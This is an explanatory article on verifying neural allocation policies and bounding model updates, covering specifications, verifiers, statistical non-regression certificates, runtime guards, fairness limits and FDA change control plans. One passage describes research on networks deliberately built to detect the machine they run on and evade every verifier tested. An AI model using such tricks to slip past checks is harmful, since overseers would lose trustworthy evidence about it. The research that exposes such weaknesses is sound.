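# Verifying that AI resource-allocation policies and model updates stay within set limits

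## What it means to keep a learned policy within limits

An allocation policy is a rule that divides a scarce resource, such as radio capacity, computing time, electricity or money, based on the observed state of a system. Engineers used to write these rules by hand, but for a growing number of systems they now train a neural network instead and retrain it when conditions change. Verifying such a system means stating a limit on what it may do and producing evidence that it stays within that limit. The training needs a limit too. Retraining on new data is the most familiar example of an update rule, which is any procedure that changes a model's parameters, code or settings.

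A mobile phone operator, for example, needs an allocation policy to share one stock of radio capacity among its users. It sorts them into groups with similar needs and signs a service agreement for each group. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) examines three learned controllers, including CMARS, which allocates this capacity. CMARS receives measurements such as signal quality, recent breaches of the agreement and demand from other groups, and it returns the number of capacity units that one group gets. The aim is to use as few units as the agreements allow.

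A hospital model that sorts scans into suspicious and clear can illustrate an update rule. After the hospital buys new scanners and its mix of patients shifts, the developer retrains the model on recent scans. Training on new data can erase what a model learned from old data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. As Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, regulators and internal auditors therefore want the whole model evaluated again after a change, which is often too slow, too expensive, or impossible because the old data are unavailable.

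The two problems are connected because a proof applies only to the exact parameters that were checked, so it may not hold after an update. Zangooei and colleagues checked a video-streaming policy at successive points in its training. The policy met more of the limits as training went on, but it later stopped meeting some that a verifier had already proved it met.

### How a network turns a state into an allocation

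The networks in these controllers pass numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results together with a constant, and then applies a simple nonlinear step. The usual step is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. One version of CMARS has 19 inputs, two layers of 32 ReLU units each, and 30 outputs, one for each possible allocation. The controller picks the allocation with the highest output. This network has 2,686 weights and constants in total, far fewer than a language model has.

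Small networks can still hide surprises. Here is an invented one with a single input x, the demand from other groups on a scale from 0 to 1, and three ReLU units. The allocation is

y = 3 + 26,000 · ReLU(x − 0.500) − 52,000 · ReLU(x − 0.501) + 26,000 · ReLU(x − 0.502).

The group gets 3 units when x is at most 0.500, because every ReLU term is zero, and also when x is at least 0.502, because the terms cancel. Between those points the allocation spikes. At x = 0.501 only the first term is active. It contributes 26,000 × 0.001 = 26 units, so the group gets 29.

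A learned policy can follow a rule that nobody would write by hand, because its weights come from reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the program receives a state, takes an action, gets a reward (a number that scores the result), and adjusts its weights to increase its total reward over time. *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) defines the goal of training as finding the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

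This way of training creates two problems for anyone who wants to set limits. First, nobody knows the best allocation for each state in advance, so the limit can't simply be a list of right answers. Second, a state that rarely comes up in training hardly affects the total reward, so the policy can behave badly there and still score almost as well. Several of the failures that Zangooei and colleagues found in CMARS seem to occur in such states.

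### Specifications, counterexamples and verifiers

Ordinary language is rarely precise enough to define a limit. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues start from a plain-language requirement that a temperature must never go above 60°C. A safety engineer states the requirement, a control engineer turns it into concrete bounds, and a specialist in formal methods turns the bounds into formulas that a tool can read. They often have to repeat these steps several times. The result is a specification, a limit so precise that any given behaviour either meets it or breaks it.

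Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard form for a network f:

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y.

Whenever the input lies in the set X, the output must lie in the set Y. X is the input range, the set of states over which the limit is supposed to hold. For the invented network, X could be all demands from 0 to 1 and Y all allocations of at most 10 units. This form covers only one decision at a time. A limit such as "no job waits forever" needs other tools because it concerns a sequence of decisions in which each allocation changes the next state.

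An input in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute the specification. For the invented network, x = 0.501 is a counterexample. Real controllers have them too. Zangooei and colleagues specified, roughly, that a tiny change in the measurements must not cause a big change in the allocation. They found a lightly loaded state in which CMARS allocates 3 units, but allocates 29 when its inputs, which all range from 0 to 1, shift by at most 0.001. Measurement noise could easily shift the inputs by that much.

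A policy can meet its specification and still perform badly. For example, a controller that always allocates 3 units passes every test for sudden jumps, and an update rule that never changes the model never causes forgetting. Such limits are worth checking on a system that already performs well on its usual measures.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a specification for every input in the range or find a counterexample. Its verdict is that the specification holds, that it fails, or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never declares a false specification proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or refutes every specification. Most tools give up some completeness for speed. For example, a fast method computes ranges of values through the layers instead of single numbers. In the invented network, for demands from 0.6 to 1, the three ReLU units lie between 0.1 and 0.5,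 between 0.099 and 0.499, and between 0.098 and 0.498. If the method treats them as free to vary independently, it calculates a largest possible allocation of 20,803 units. The true allocation is 3 throughout, so a limit of 10 holds, but the method cannot confirm it and has to return "unknown", which makes the method sound but incomplete.

Complete methods split the problem into cases according to which ReLU units are active. With 64 units there are up to 2⁶⁴ cases. Good tools rule out most of them without checking each one, but the problem is NP-complete, so running time can increase sharply as networks grow. Practitioners tolerate an "unknown" result far more readily than a wrong one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2026 round of the yearly contest for these tools, a correct verdict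 earned 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earned nothing, and a wrong verdict lost 150.

### Incumbent and candidate

An update usually calls for a comparative limit. The developer wants to know whether the proposed replacement (the candidate) is worse than the model in use (the incumbent) by more than some tolerance.

Suppose the hospital checks both models on 1,000 scans, 900 from adults and 100 from children. The incumbent reads 828 of the adult scans and 90 of the children's scans correctly, which makes 91.8% overall. The candidate gets 846 and 85, or 93.1%. On average the candidate is better, yet for children its accuracy has dropped from 90% to 85%. If the tolerance is 2 percentage points in every subgroup, these figures point to a breach that the average conceals. (With only 100 children's scans the drop could also be partly chance, which is why the decision needs a statistical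 test.)

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, write the limit as Dₛ ≥ −εₛ for every subgroup s, where Dₛ is the candidate's expected score minus the incumbent's and εₛ is the tolerance. The incumbent stays unless there is enough evidence that the candidate meets this limit. A non-inferiority test, as described in *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), starts by assuming that the candidate is unacceptably worse and accepts it only if the data contradict that assumption. This burden of proof matters because the opposite rule, which releases the candidate unless someone detects harm, gets easier to pass the less data there is.

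A developer can also put the limit on the update rule instead of on one candidate. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call an update rule safe if, whatever new data it receives, the resulting model's expected loss on the old task stays at or below a bound δ. This guarantee is much stronger because it covers candidates that don't exist yet, but it also requires that the incumbent already meet the bound.

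### Why testing on samples cannot prove a universal limit

The invented network gives 3 units in all 101 tests at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. It still exceeds its limit of 10, because its output spikes between two test points. Any finite set of tests leaves such gaps, and the results alone can't rule out a spike in one of them. Edsger Dijkstra argued in *Structured programming* that tests of ordinary software can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. Knowing how fast the output can change would close the gaps. If it never changes faster than 26,000 units per unit of input, 1,859 evenly spaced tests would settle whether this one-input network stays within its limit. But that knowledge has to come from the weights, and with the 19 inputs of CMARS the same spacing would take about 10⁶² tests.

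Samples can support a claim about how often a system fails if they resemble what it will encounter in use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defends safety tests on this ground against critics who think them nearly worthless. If a system fails 1% of the time, the chance that it gets through 299 independent trials without a failure is 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. So 299 clean trials are decent evidence against a failure rate that high. Equally strong evidence against a rate of one in a million requires about three million clean trials. Life-critical systems in aviation have had to aim for failure probabilities as low as one in a billion per mission, and testing to the same standard would require about three billion clean missions, which is impractical.

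### Four kinds of assurance

Testing alone is not enough for some limits, so engineers use four kinds of assurance. These differ in the claim they support and in what the person checking needs to have.

| Assurance | Claim it supports | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The specification holds for every input in a stated range | The weights, and a specification in a form the verifier accepts |
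| Statistical certificate | Average performance on a stated distribution is within tolerance, with a known chance of error | Fresh test data that played no part in building the candidate |
| Runtime guard | No decision takes effect if it breaks the rule that the guard checks | A place in the decision loop, and a rule simple enough to check in time |
| Outside audit | The failures it finds are real, and those it misses are probably rare among inputs like the ones it tried | Permission to query the system, and sometimes its weights |

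A proof gives the strongest guarantee about the policy itself, but only for inputs within the specified range. It also applies to an idealised mathematical version of the network, while the deployed network runs on hardware that rounds every number. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks built to detect details of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its arithmetic, and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier tested was vulnerable. An honestly trained controller is unlikely to contain anything like these deliberately malicious networks, but rounding can still affect ordinary verification. The organisers of the 2026 contest had to specify a single software environment for checking counterexamples, because an input very close to the limit can violate it on one machine but not on another.

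A statistical certificate is the natural choice for the hospital because nobody can specify which pixel patterns should count as suspicious. The certificate that Zhang and colleagues describe bounds the probability, over repeated use of the whole release procedure, of releasing a model that violates its tolerance in any subgroup. It does not give the probability that this particular model is safe, and it does not cover single predictions, subgroups that nobody defined beforehand, or changes in the patients after the test. The developer must also freeze the candidate model before looking at the test data. If the model fails and the developer adjusts it and retests it on the same scans, the stated error rate no longer holds.

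A runtime guard keeps working after an update because it does not depend on the weights. Capping the invented controller at 10 units would make the spike at 0.501 harmless to everyone else, though 10 units may not be right for the group in that state. Kazak and colleagues found states in which a cloud scheduler tries to start a job on a machine that is already full. A two-line rule that forces it to wait would prevent this, and some of the systems they tested already have such overriding rules. But a guard has to detect a violation when it happens. It can check whether an allocation exceeds a cap, but it can't enforce a limit on average accuracy, because nobody knows the right answer at the moment a scan is misread.

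Outside auditors can often only query a policy. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) distinguishes auditors who draw test cases at random, those who choose each query based on earlier answers, and those who can inspect the weights. If a failure occurs in a fraction ε of random tests, finding it with probability 1 − η takes about ln(1/η)/ε tests. A failure that occurs in one test out of 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests to find with 95% probability. The failure rate that matters is the rate in use, which may be far higher than the rate in the tests. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow, bought by someone who drives in snow on nearly every trip.

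## Writing limits on how resources are allocated

Every kind of assurance requires a written limit. These limits range from caps on a single decision to rules about a sequence of decisions. In the formulas, aᵢ is the amount group i receives, C is the total capacity, and π(x) is the allocation under policy π in state x.

### Caps and conservation

The simplest limit is a hard cap, 0 ≤ aᵢ ≤ cᵢ, where aᵢ is group i's share and cᵢ is the most it may hold. A conservation limit applies to the sum of the shares. If C is the total available, the limit is a₁ + … + aₙ = C when the policy must hand out everything, or a₁ + … + aₙ ≤ C when it may keep some back.

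In *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026) study an allocator that must accept or reject each job on arrival, without knowing which jobs will come later. It may accept a job only if enough of every resource is free and the job can finish by the end of the last time slot. For example, if 4 processors and 10 gigabytes of memory are free, the allocator must reject a job that needs 3 processors and 12 gigabytes.

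A conservation limit can easily be too coarse to catch local imbalances. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, train networks to choose the operating point of a power grid. At every connection point, generation minus demand has to equal the power flowing into the rest of the grid. The researchers accept a total imbalance of up to 1%. On a grid with 793 connection points, one of their networks came close to that, matching 98.7% of total demand, but it matched individual loads to only 84.9%. The total looked better because surpluses in some places cancelled shortfalls in others. A limit meant to protect every customer therefore needs a separate equation for each one.

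Conservation can also involve several runs of the same network. The radio controller CMARS sets one group's allocation at a time. If it gives 12 units to each of three groups when only 30 exist, the total of 36 exceeds the supply, even though each allocation is within it. One remedy is to give each run the amount still free as an input and cap its allocation at that amount.

### Limits on the rate of change

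A rate limit has the form |a(t+1) − a(t)| ≤ r, where a(t) is the allocation at time step t. The limit can also be a percentage of the current allocation. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, can add copies of a program as demand grows. Kubernetes' *KEP-853* describes a setting that lets the number of copies grow by at most 900% every 60 seconds. Starting from one copy, that permits 10, then 100, then 1,000. The setting is for applications that need to grow fast, but it also shows how quickly a percentage limit can become too loose to be useful, since the permitted increase grows with the allocation.

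A rate limit compares allocations at two times, so it cannot be applied directly to a network whose input describes only the present. Giraud and colleagues leave limits on how fast generators can change their output to future work. But if the policy also takes the previous allocation, x_prev, as an input, the limit becomes |π(x) − x_prev| ≤ r, which involves only a single run of the network.

### Comparing two runs of one policy

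Other limits concern how the policy responds when its inputs change. Zangooei and colleagues give them a common form:

for every x ∈ X and every s with lᵢ ≤ sᵢ ≤ uᵢ: f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d.

Here, s is a perturbation (a shift in the inputs), and lᵢ and uᵢ bound the shift in input i. The function f compares the two resulting allocations, and d is the tolerance.

For a robustness limit, every input may shift by up to ε in either direction, and f(y, z) = |y − z|. Shifts of this size in the measurements can move the allocation by at most d. This protects against noise and against anyone who slightly alters the measurements to gain capacity.

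For a monotonicity limit, only selected inputs change, and only in one direction. When other groups' demand rises by up to ε, the allocation to this group should not rise by more than d, so f(y, z) = z − y. When signal quality drops, each radio unit carries less data, so the allocation should not fall by more than d, and f(y, z) = y − z. Zangooei and colleagues give z − y in their general formula for a policy that should increase with its input, but that expression limits rises and so fits a policy that should decrease. Their descriptions of the individual limits have the right direction. Testing the formula on two numbers catches this kind of error. For example, if an allocation correctly rises from 5 to 25, z − y is 20, which would wrongly count as a breach of d = 16.

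Monotonicity matters even more where people can gain by lying. In Dehghan and colleagues' setting, owners report the value, duration and demand of their jobs, and the allocator cannot check these reports before it decides. For a given time and current load, a higher reported value must never turn an acceptance into a rejection, and a longer duration or larger demand must never turn a rejection into an acceptance. The owner of an accepted job pays the lowest value at which the policy would still have accepted it.

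Suppose 40 is the lowest reported value at which the policy accepts a job. An owner whose job is worth 60 pays 40 whether they report 60 or 600, so exaggerating gains them nothing. An owner whose job is worth 30 could get it accepted by reporting 45, but would pay 40 and lose 10. Asking for more resources than the job needs can raise the price but never lower it, and asking for less means paying for a job that never finishes. This argument depends on monotonicity, because if the policy accepted a job at 40 but rejected the same job at 60, the first owner would do best to understate its value.

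Some plausible monotonicity limits rule out better policies. One such limit would require the allocator to accept any job when the system is quiet that it would accept when the system is busier. Dehghan and colleagues give a counterexample in which low-value jobs need only resource 1, while high-value jobs need resources 1 and 2 together. While resource 2 is busy, no high-value job can start, so the allocator should accept a low-value one. When resource 2 is free, the allocator should often reject the same low-value job to keep resource 1 open for a high-value one.

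### Minimum shares and fairness between groups

A minimum share has the form a_g ≥ m_g · C, where m_g is the fraction of capacity C guaranteed to group g. ETSI's *5G Network Resource Model (NRM)* (2025), written by the mobile telephony standards body 3GPP, is a standard for such shares in mobile networks. It requires the minimum percentages of groups sharing the same equipment to add up to at most 100, since the operator could not otherwise meet them all at once. The maximum percentages may add up to more. With minimums of 50%, 30% and 10%, the groups sharing a cell with 30 units are guaranteed 15, 9 and 3 units, which leaves 3 to allocate as needed.

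A draft amendment by 3GPP describes the minimum as a quota guaranteed for the group's use. If other groups may borrow idle capacity, the limit should be a_g ≥ min(D_g, m_g · C), where D_g is the group's demand, so that a group with nothing to send needs no allocation. Under the simpler limit a_g ≥ m_g · C, a policy that sensibly lends out idle units would fail.

Limits can also contradict each other. Suppose a group must get at least 10 units whenever it has enough traffic to use them, but no allocation may change by more than 2 units per step. If a group with 0 units goes from idle to that busy in one step, no policy can satisfy both limits, so someone has to decide which one takes priority.

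Fairness requires a decision about what should be equal. Suppose 30 units are available, group A wants 30 and group B wants 10. One possible limit says that the fractions of demand served may differ by at most δ:

|a_A/D_A − a_B/D_B| ≤ δ.

Giving A 20 units and B 10 serves 67% of A's demand and all of B's, a gap of 33 percentage points. Giving A 22 and B 8 serves 73% and 80%, a gap of 7 points. If the allowed gap δ is 10 points, only the second split passes. Another common fairness rule is that no group may hold more than a group whose demand is unmet. Under that rule, the first split passes and the second fails, because A holds 22 units while B is still 2 short. A verifier can check a split against either limit but cannot decide which limit to apply.

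The choice also affects which tools will work. In *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, Dethise, Canini and Narodytska check limits that are linear in the policy's inputs and outputs. A fixed minimum share is linear, but the limit on fractions is not, because it divides an output by an input. The developer can make it linear by fixing the demands in advance or by replacing the formula with a linear approximation.

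A fairness limit can also compare two runs. Swapping the data for groups A and B should swap their allocations, to within d. This fits the general form if the perturbation s can depend on x.

### Limits over time

A policy can meet every limit on individual decisions and still fail gradually. Suppose a group's traffic arrives at 10 units per second and the policy always serves 9.9 units per second. Each decision is within 1% of demand, yet after an hour the backlog is 360 units and still growing. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) makes the same point about robustness, noting that a policy that is robust at every step can still end up in an unsafe state as small errors compound.

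Some limits over time say that something bad never happens. From every permitted starting state, and at every later step t, the system must stay out of the unsafe states. "No job waits forever" says instead that something good eventually happens. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences, it becomes

G(waiting → F running),

where G means "at every step from now on" and F means "at some later step". No finite log can refute this limit, because the job might still start tomorrow. A deadline is more useful to an operator: every waiting job starts within 100 steps, say. A single log can show a breach of that. Proving either version requires a model of how the system reacts to each allocation.

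### One state or a whole range

Earlier tools for networking policies mostly checked limits that apply to one chosen state. Zangooei and colleagues give an example for Pensieve, a learned policy that picks the quality of each segment in a video stream. If the player has at most one segment in reserve and the connection is as slow as a stated speed, Pensieve should not pick the highest quality. An expert can write this limit easily because the right response is obvious.

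Even a billion limits, each set around a single state, would cover almost none of the possible states for CMARS. A limit that covers shifts of up to 0.01 around one state spans 2% of each input's range. Because CMARS has 19 inputs, that is only about 5 × 10⁻³³ of all possible states by volume.

The invented network with the spike at 0.501 fails in the same way. At x = 0.3, shifts of up to 0.01 leave the allocation at 3 units, so a robustness limit tied to that state holds. The same limit fails when it covers the whole range from 0 to 1, because the allocation is 3 at x = 0.500 and 29 at x = 0.501. Writing the limit over the whole range doesn't require guessing where the spike is. However, such a limit usually has to compare allocations, since few single allocations are right or wrong in every state.

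### How loose the radio controller's limit is

For the version of CMARS with 30 allocation levels, Zangooei and colleagues set ε = 0.01 and d = 16. They describe their tolerances as moderate to large changes relative to the number of levels, and 16 is very large. With these settings, a measurement error of 1% of the scale may move a group from 3 units to 19 without a breach. A group at either of the two middle levels can move to any other level without a breach, and two allocations drawn at random would comply at least three times out of four. Two permitted steps, with a total measurement shift of 0.02, can take a group from the lowest level to the highest.

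The tolerance also weakens monotonicity. When d = 0, the size of ε hardly matters, because a large rise in congestion is a chain of small ones, and if none of those increases a group's share, the large rise can't either. This reasoning fails when d = 16. A group's share may then climb from 5 to 20 units as other groups' demand rises from 0.50 to 0.51, and the policy still passes a limit meant to stop it from rewarding congestion.

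In an earlier paper on the same controller, *Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms*, Zangooei, Tahmasbi Arashloo and Boutaba (2023) set a stricter monotonicity requirement, with no tolerance. They found that a perturbation of just 0.0001 could move the allocation by 16 of the 30 units, which they called surprising. A jump of that size is exactly at the limit in the 2026 paper.

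It is not clear whether a change of exactly d breaks the limit. According to the 2026 text, a policy breaks the limit when its allocation changes by more than d. The tool that checks the limit tests each pair of levels that would be a breach separately, so the number of pairs shows which rule it applies. With 30 levels and d = 16, 14 upward changes are exactly 16 levels, 13 are exactly 17, and so on down to one change of 29. Changes of more than 16 therefore make 13 + 12 + … + 1 = 91 pairs, and changes of 16 or more make 105. The paper reports 105, so the tool appears to count a change of exactly d as a breach, and the other versions show the same pattern.

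| Policy | Levels | d | Pairs at least d apart (tested) | Pairs more than d apart (as the text defines a breach) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMARS, larger version | 30 | 16 | 105 | 91 |
| CMARS, smaller version | 15 | 8 | 28 | 21 |
| Pensieve | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

One of the reported counterexamples depends on this difference. In the smaller version of CMARS, a slight perturbation moved the allocation from 9 units to 1, a change of exactly 8. The tool counts this as a violation, although the written limit permits it. The error is on the safe side, since a policy that passes the stricter test also meets the written limit, but a reported failure may not breach the limit as written. For whole units, the wording "at most 15" would have been unambiguous.

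### Choosing the input range

If a policy meets a limit over too wide a range, it also meets it in every real state within that range. However, checking a wider range takes longer and can produce counterexamples that could never occur, such as heavy traffic from zero devices. If the range is too narrow, the proof is valid but leaves out real states, and the verifier's output does not show that they are missing.

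Dethise and colleagues separate facts about the system from expectations about the policy. For example, a video player cannot store more than its memory holds, so that limit belongs in the input range. Developers can set such bounds by hand or infer them from training data by taking the lowest and highest recorded values of each input, or by listing the values if there are only a few. Inferring bounds this way misses gaps between separate intervals and relations between inputs. It also excludes real conditions more extreme than the training data, which could include the surge the operator most needs to plan for.

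Stating a range as a percentage of each input can make it sound wider than it is. Zangooei and colleagues checked Aurora, a learned policy that sets how fast a computer sends data over a network, on the middle 70% of each input's range. Aurora met all three limits there but broke all three over the full range. Because it has nine inputs, the middle 70% of each covers only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the possible states by volume. The other 96% includes every state in which any input is near its highest or lowest value.

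Narrowing the range can also make an unchanged policy pass. Giraud and colleagues began with loads between 60% and 100% of their nominal values, which leaves out a night when demand falls to half. They then moved both ends inwards, towards a single point at 80%. For the networks that set generators directly, nearly all the worst-case violations disappeared, and at most 5% of any original violation remained. They did this to study the effect, but a developer under pressure could do the same and report only the last result. Zangooei and colleagues suggest refining the range when a counterexample is too uncommon to matter. That is reasonable if the state is impossible, and the developer should record why it is. If the state is only rare, removing it leaves a known failure outside the check.

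### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance d should be based on the consequences of a change, and ε on the accuracy of the measurements. If a group usually gets 10 units and needs 8 to meet its service agreement, noise alone should not reduce its allocation by more than 2 units, whatever the policy currently does. Setting d just above the policy's worst observed jump would only describe its current behavior, not limit it.

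A tolerance can also be too tight. For whole units and a range without gaps, only a policy that allocates the same amount in every state can meet a robustness limit with d = 0, because a chain of small shifts connects any two states. A limit can also hold trivially because its conditions contradict each other, so no state satisfies them. One way to detect such a limit is to check whether a deliberately bad policy also passes.

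A single limit may not suit every case. Kubernetes changes the number of copies of a program only if the ratio of measured to target load differs from 1 by more than a set amount, by default 10%. With 100 copies and a ratio of 1.07, it makes no change. The same setting can leave a program with 1,000 copies almost 100 short. Kubernetes' *KEP-4951* proposes letting users set the value separately for each application. Similarly, a jump of 16 units is a larger relative change for a group that holds 3 than for one that holds 25.

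Developers can also report the smallest tolerance they can prove and let readers judge whether it is acceptable. Giraud and colleagues find this tolerance by repeatedly halving the interval that must contain the worst violation. On the 793-point grid, one network never exceeded a generator's limit on active power in 5,000 test scenarios. Over the full range, however, the smallest violation bound they could prove was 4.11 in the grid's standard units. The true worst case may be lower because the search had a time limit, but reporting only the test results would have hidden this uncertainty.

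### Why reinforcement learning makes this harder

Giraud and colleagues used a conventional solver to compute good answers for 55,000 power-grid demand scenarios, then trained their networks to imitate the results. A developer who has such answers can use them to set a limit, for instance that the network's cost must stay within 5% of the solver's. Reinforcement learning usually starts without known answers, so the limits on CMARS compare two runs instead of specifying the right allocation.

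An older, trusted policy can partly replace the missing answers. Zangooei and colleagues' general form also allows comparisons between two policies, so a developer can require the learned policy to stay within d units of the old one. But a small d rules out the improvements that motivated the training, and increasing it lets errors through. Zangooei and colleagues also suggest searching recorded data for inputs that consistently push the allocation up or down, and proposing each as a monotonicity limit. An expert would still have to review the proposed limits, because a consistent pattern in the policy's allocations may be a mistake.

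Reinforcement learning also makes the range harder to set because, as Marzari and colleagues point out, a policy influences which states it encounters. For example, a scheduler that clears queues quickly will not encounter the long queues that a slower one would. Logs from the current scheduler therefore show the states it brought about, and a range drawn from them may leave out states that only its replacement would create.

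## Writing limits on how a model may change

A limit on allocations applies to a policy with fixed parameters. When a developer retrains the policy, the change needs its own limit. Whoever writes that limit has to decide what to measure, which earlier model to compare with, and whether to approve a single model or the procedure that produces new ones.

### What the limit bounds

The most direct limit caps how much each parameter may change. If θᵢ is a parameter of the incumbent and θ′ᵢ is the same parameter in the candidate, the limit is |θ′ᵢ − θᵢ| ≤ r for every i. Checking it takes no test data, but a small change in the parameters can have a large effect on the model's behavior.

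In the invented network with the spike, raising the last unit's threshold by 0.001, from 0.502 to 0.503, stops the three ReLU terms from canceling. The network then allocates −23 units, an impossible amount, at every demand from 0.503 to 1. But swapping the first two ReLU units, with weights of 26,000 and −52,000, changes both weights by 78,000 without changing any allocation, because the order of a sum doesn't matter. A parameter limit is therefore useful mainly when someone has proved what every model within it does. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute regions of parameters that come with such a proof.

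A limit on individual outputs compares the two models input by input. For an allocation policy π and its retrained version π′, the limit can be |π′(x) − π(x)| ≤ d for every x in the input range. For the hospital model that sorts scans, a natural limit is a cap on the share of scans that the incumbent reads correctly and the candidate misreads. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal this share. In the hospital's test of 1,000 scans, the incumbent made 72 errors on adults and 10 on children, and the candidate made 54 and 15. At least 5 of the candidate's 69 errors must be on scans the incumbent read correctly, but all 69 could be. A doctor who has learned which scans the incumbent reads well would be much worse off with 69 new errors than with 5.

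Output limits also have a drawback. A cap on all changed outputs blocks corrections along with new errors, and telling the two apart requires knowing the right answers.

When the right answers are available, developers usually set limits on average performance. The average can hide harm, for example when an update reduces one type of error but increases another. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans are suspicious. The current model catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 50 clear scans, so its accuracy is 94.5%. The proposed update catches 35 and wrongly flags 20, which raises accuracy to 96.5% but triples the number of missed cases from 5 to 15. Medical limits therefore usually treat sensitivity (the share of real cases that the model catches) and specificity (the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears) separately.

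The average can also hide a loss in one subgroup, as it did with the children's scans, so Zhang and colleagues limit the change in each subgroup's score separately (Dₛ ≥ −εₛ). They construct an example with eight subgroups of equal weight, each with a tolerance (εₛ) of 0.01. The update changes two blocks of parameters, and the developer can apply all or part of the change in each block.

| Share of the change applied | Subgroup 1 | Each of the other seven | Average | Within tolerance? |
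|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of both blocks | −0.060 | +0.140 | +0.115 | No |
| One sixth of both blocks | −0.010 | +0.023 | +0.019 | Yes, just |
| Three eighths of block 1, all of block 2 | −0.010 | +0.078 | +0.067 | Yes, just |

The full update has by far the best average, but subgroup 1 loses six times its tolerance. Scaling back the whole update until subgroup 1 is within its tolerance keeps only a sixth of the average gain, while scaling back mostly the block that causes the loss keeps 58%. Zhang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the contrast clear, and they don't claim that real networks confine fragile abilities to one block.

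Someone also has to choose the subgroups. Splitting patients by two sexes, five age bands and four scanner models gives 40 combinations. With 1,000 test scans, each combination has 25 scans on average, so a single misread scan moves a subgroup's accuracy by 4 percentage points. That is too few scans to check a tolerance of 2 points reliably. Finer subgroups protect more patients only if the hospital collects enough data to test them.

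### Which model to compare with

Zhang and colleagues compare each candidate with the current model. If each update may lower accuracy by 2 points, a model that starts at 90% can fall to 80% after five updates without breaking the limit. Comparing each candidate with the original model prevents this, because no version may then fall below 88%.

However, a limit tied only to the original model lets an update undo later improvements. Suppose earlier updates have raised accuracy to 96%. A candidate at 88% still passes, although patients would get a model 8 points less accurate than the one it replaces. If limits tied to both the original and the incumbent apply, the candidate needs at least 94%. If the incumbent had instead slipped to 89%, the limit tied to the original would keep the minimum at 88%.

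The original model's score can mean either the score recorded when it was first tested or the score it gets on current data. A model recorded at 90% might get only 84% on today's patients and scanners. A candidate that scores 85% today would then improve on the original model but fall short of the original standard. Rerunning the original on current data isolates the effect of the update, which helps in deciding whether the update did harm. The recorded score is better for keeping a promise to patients, because a decline leaves them worse off whatever caused it. Developers can make both comparisons only if they save a working copy of the original as well as its test results.

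### Approving a model or approving a procedure

A reviewer who approves a finished model has evidence about one set of parameters. The alternative is to approve the update rule. In symbols, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' condition for a safe update rule M is

for every dataset 𝒟′: E[φ(θ + M(θ, 𝒟′), x, y)] ≤ δ.

M takes the current parameters θ and new data 𝒟′ and returns a change to add to θ. The function φ measures how badly the resulting model does on a case x with correct answer y. In the experiments, φ is one minus accuracy. E is the expected value over cases from the old task, and δ is the highest loss allowed.

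This condition is very strong because it must hold for every dataset, including one chosen by an attacker. The definition includes no guarantee about the new task, because some datasets are worthless and no procedure can learn well from them. For a series of updates, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues extend the condition to every earlier task. A model that has learned five tasks in turn must therefore keep its loss within the limit on all five when it learns a sixth.

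A procedure can also test each finished model, as Zhang and colleagues' does. Retraining may then often produce bad models, but the chance of releasing one is at most α, the permitted probability of error. This guarantee is weaker than one that covers every dataset, because a bad model can pass by luck, but it works for models far too large or complicated for a proof. Medical regulators have taken this approach, although their rules usually leave α to the manufacturer's statistical plan.

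### The FDA's change control plans

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices before sale. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining a model can easily do that. Under an exception created by a law of December 2022, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with the device. If the FDA authorises both, changes that follow the plan need no further application.

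In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA recommends that a plan for an AI device include a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The August 2025 version of the guidance keeps these three parts. Although the guidance only makes recommendations, an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, its device will generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can try to seize it.

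The description of modifications lists each planned change. The FDA recommends keeping the list short and making each change specific enough to test. The manufacturer should state how often updates will come, whether software or people will apply them, and whether every device gets the same update or each hospital gets its own. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same type, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a particular group of patients. Every change must stay within the device's intended use.

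The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The manufacturer must set the acceptance criteria before the test. The developers must have no access to the test data, which should generally come from different sites than the training data. The FDA also asks for a comparison with both the original device and its latest version, which addresses both risks of comparing with only one.

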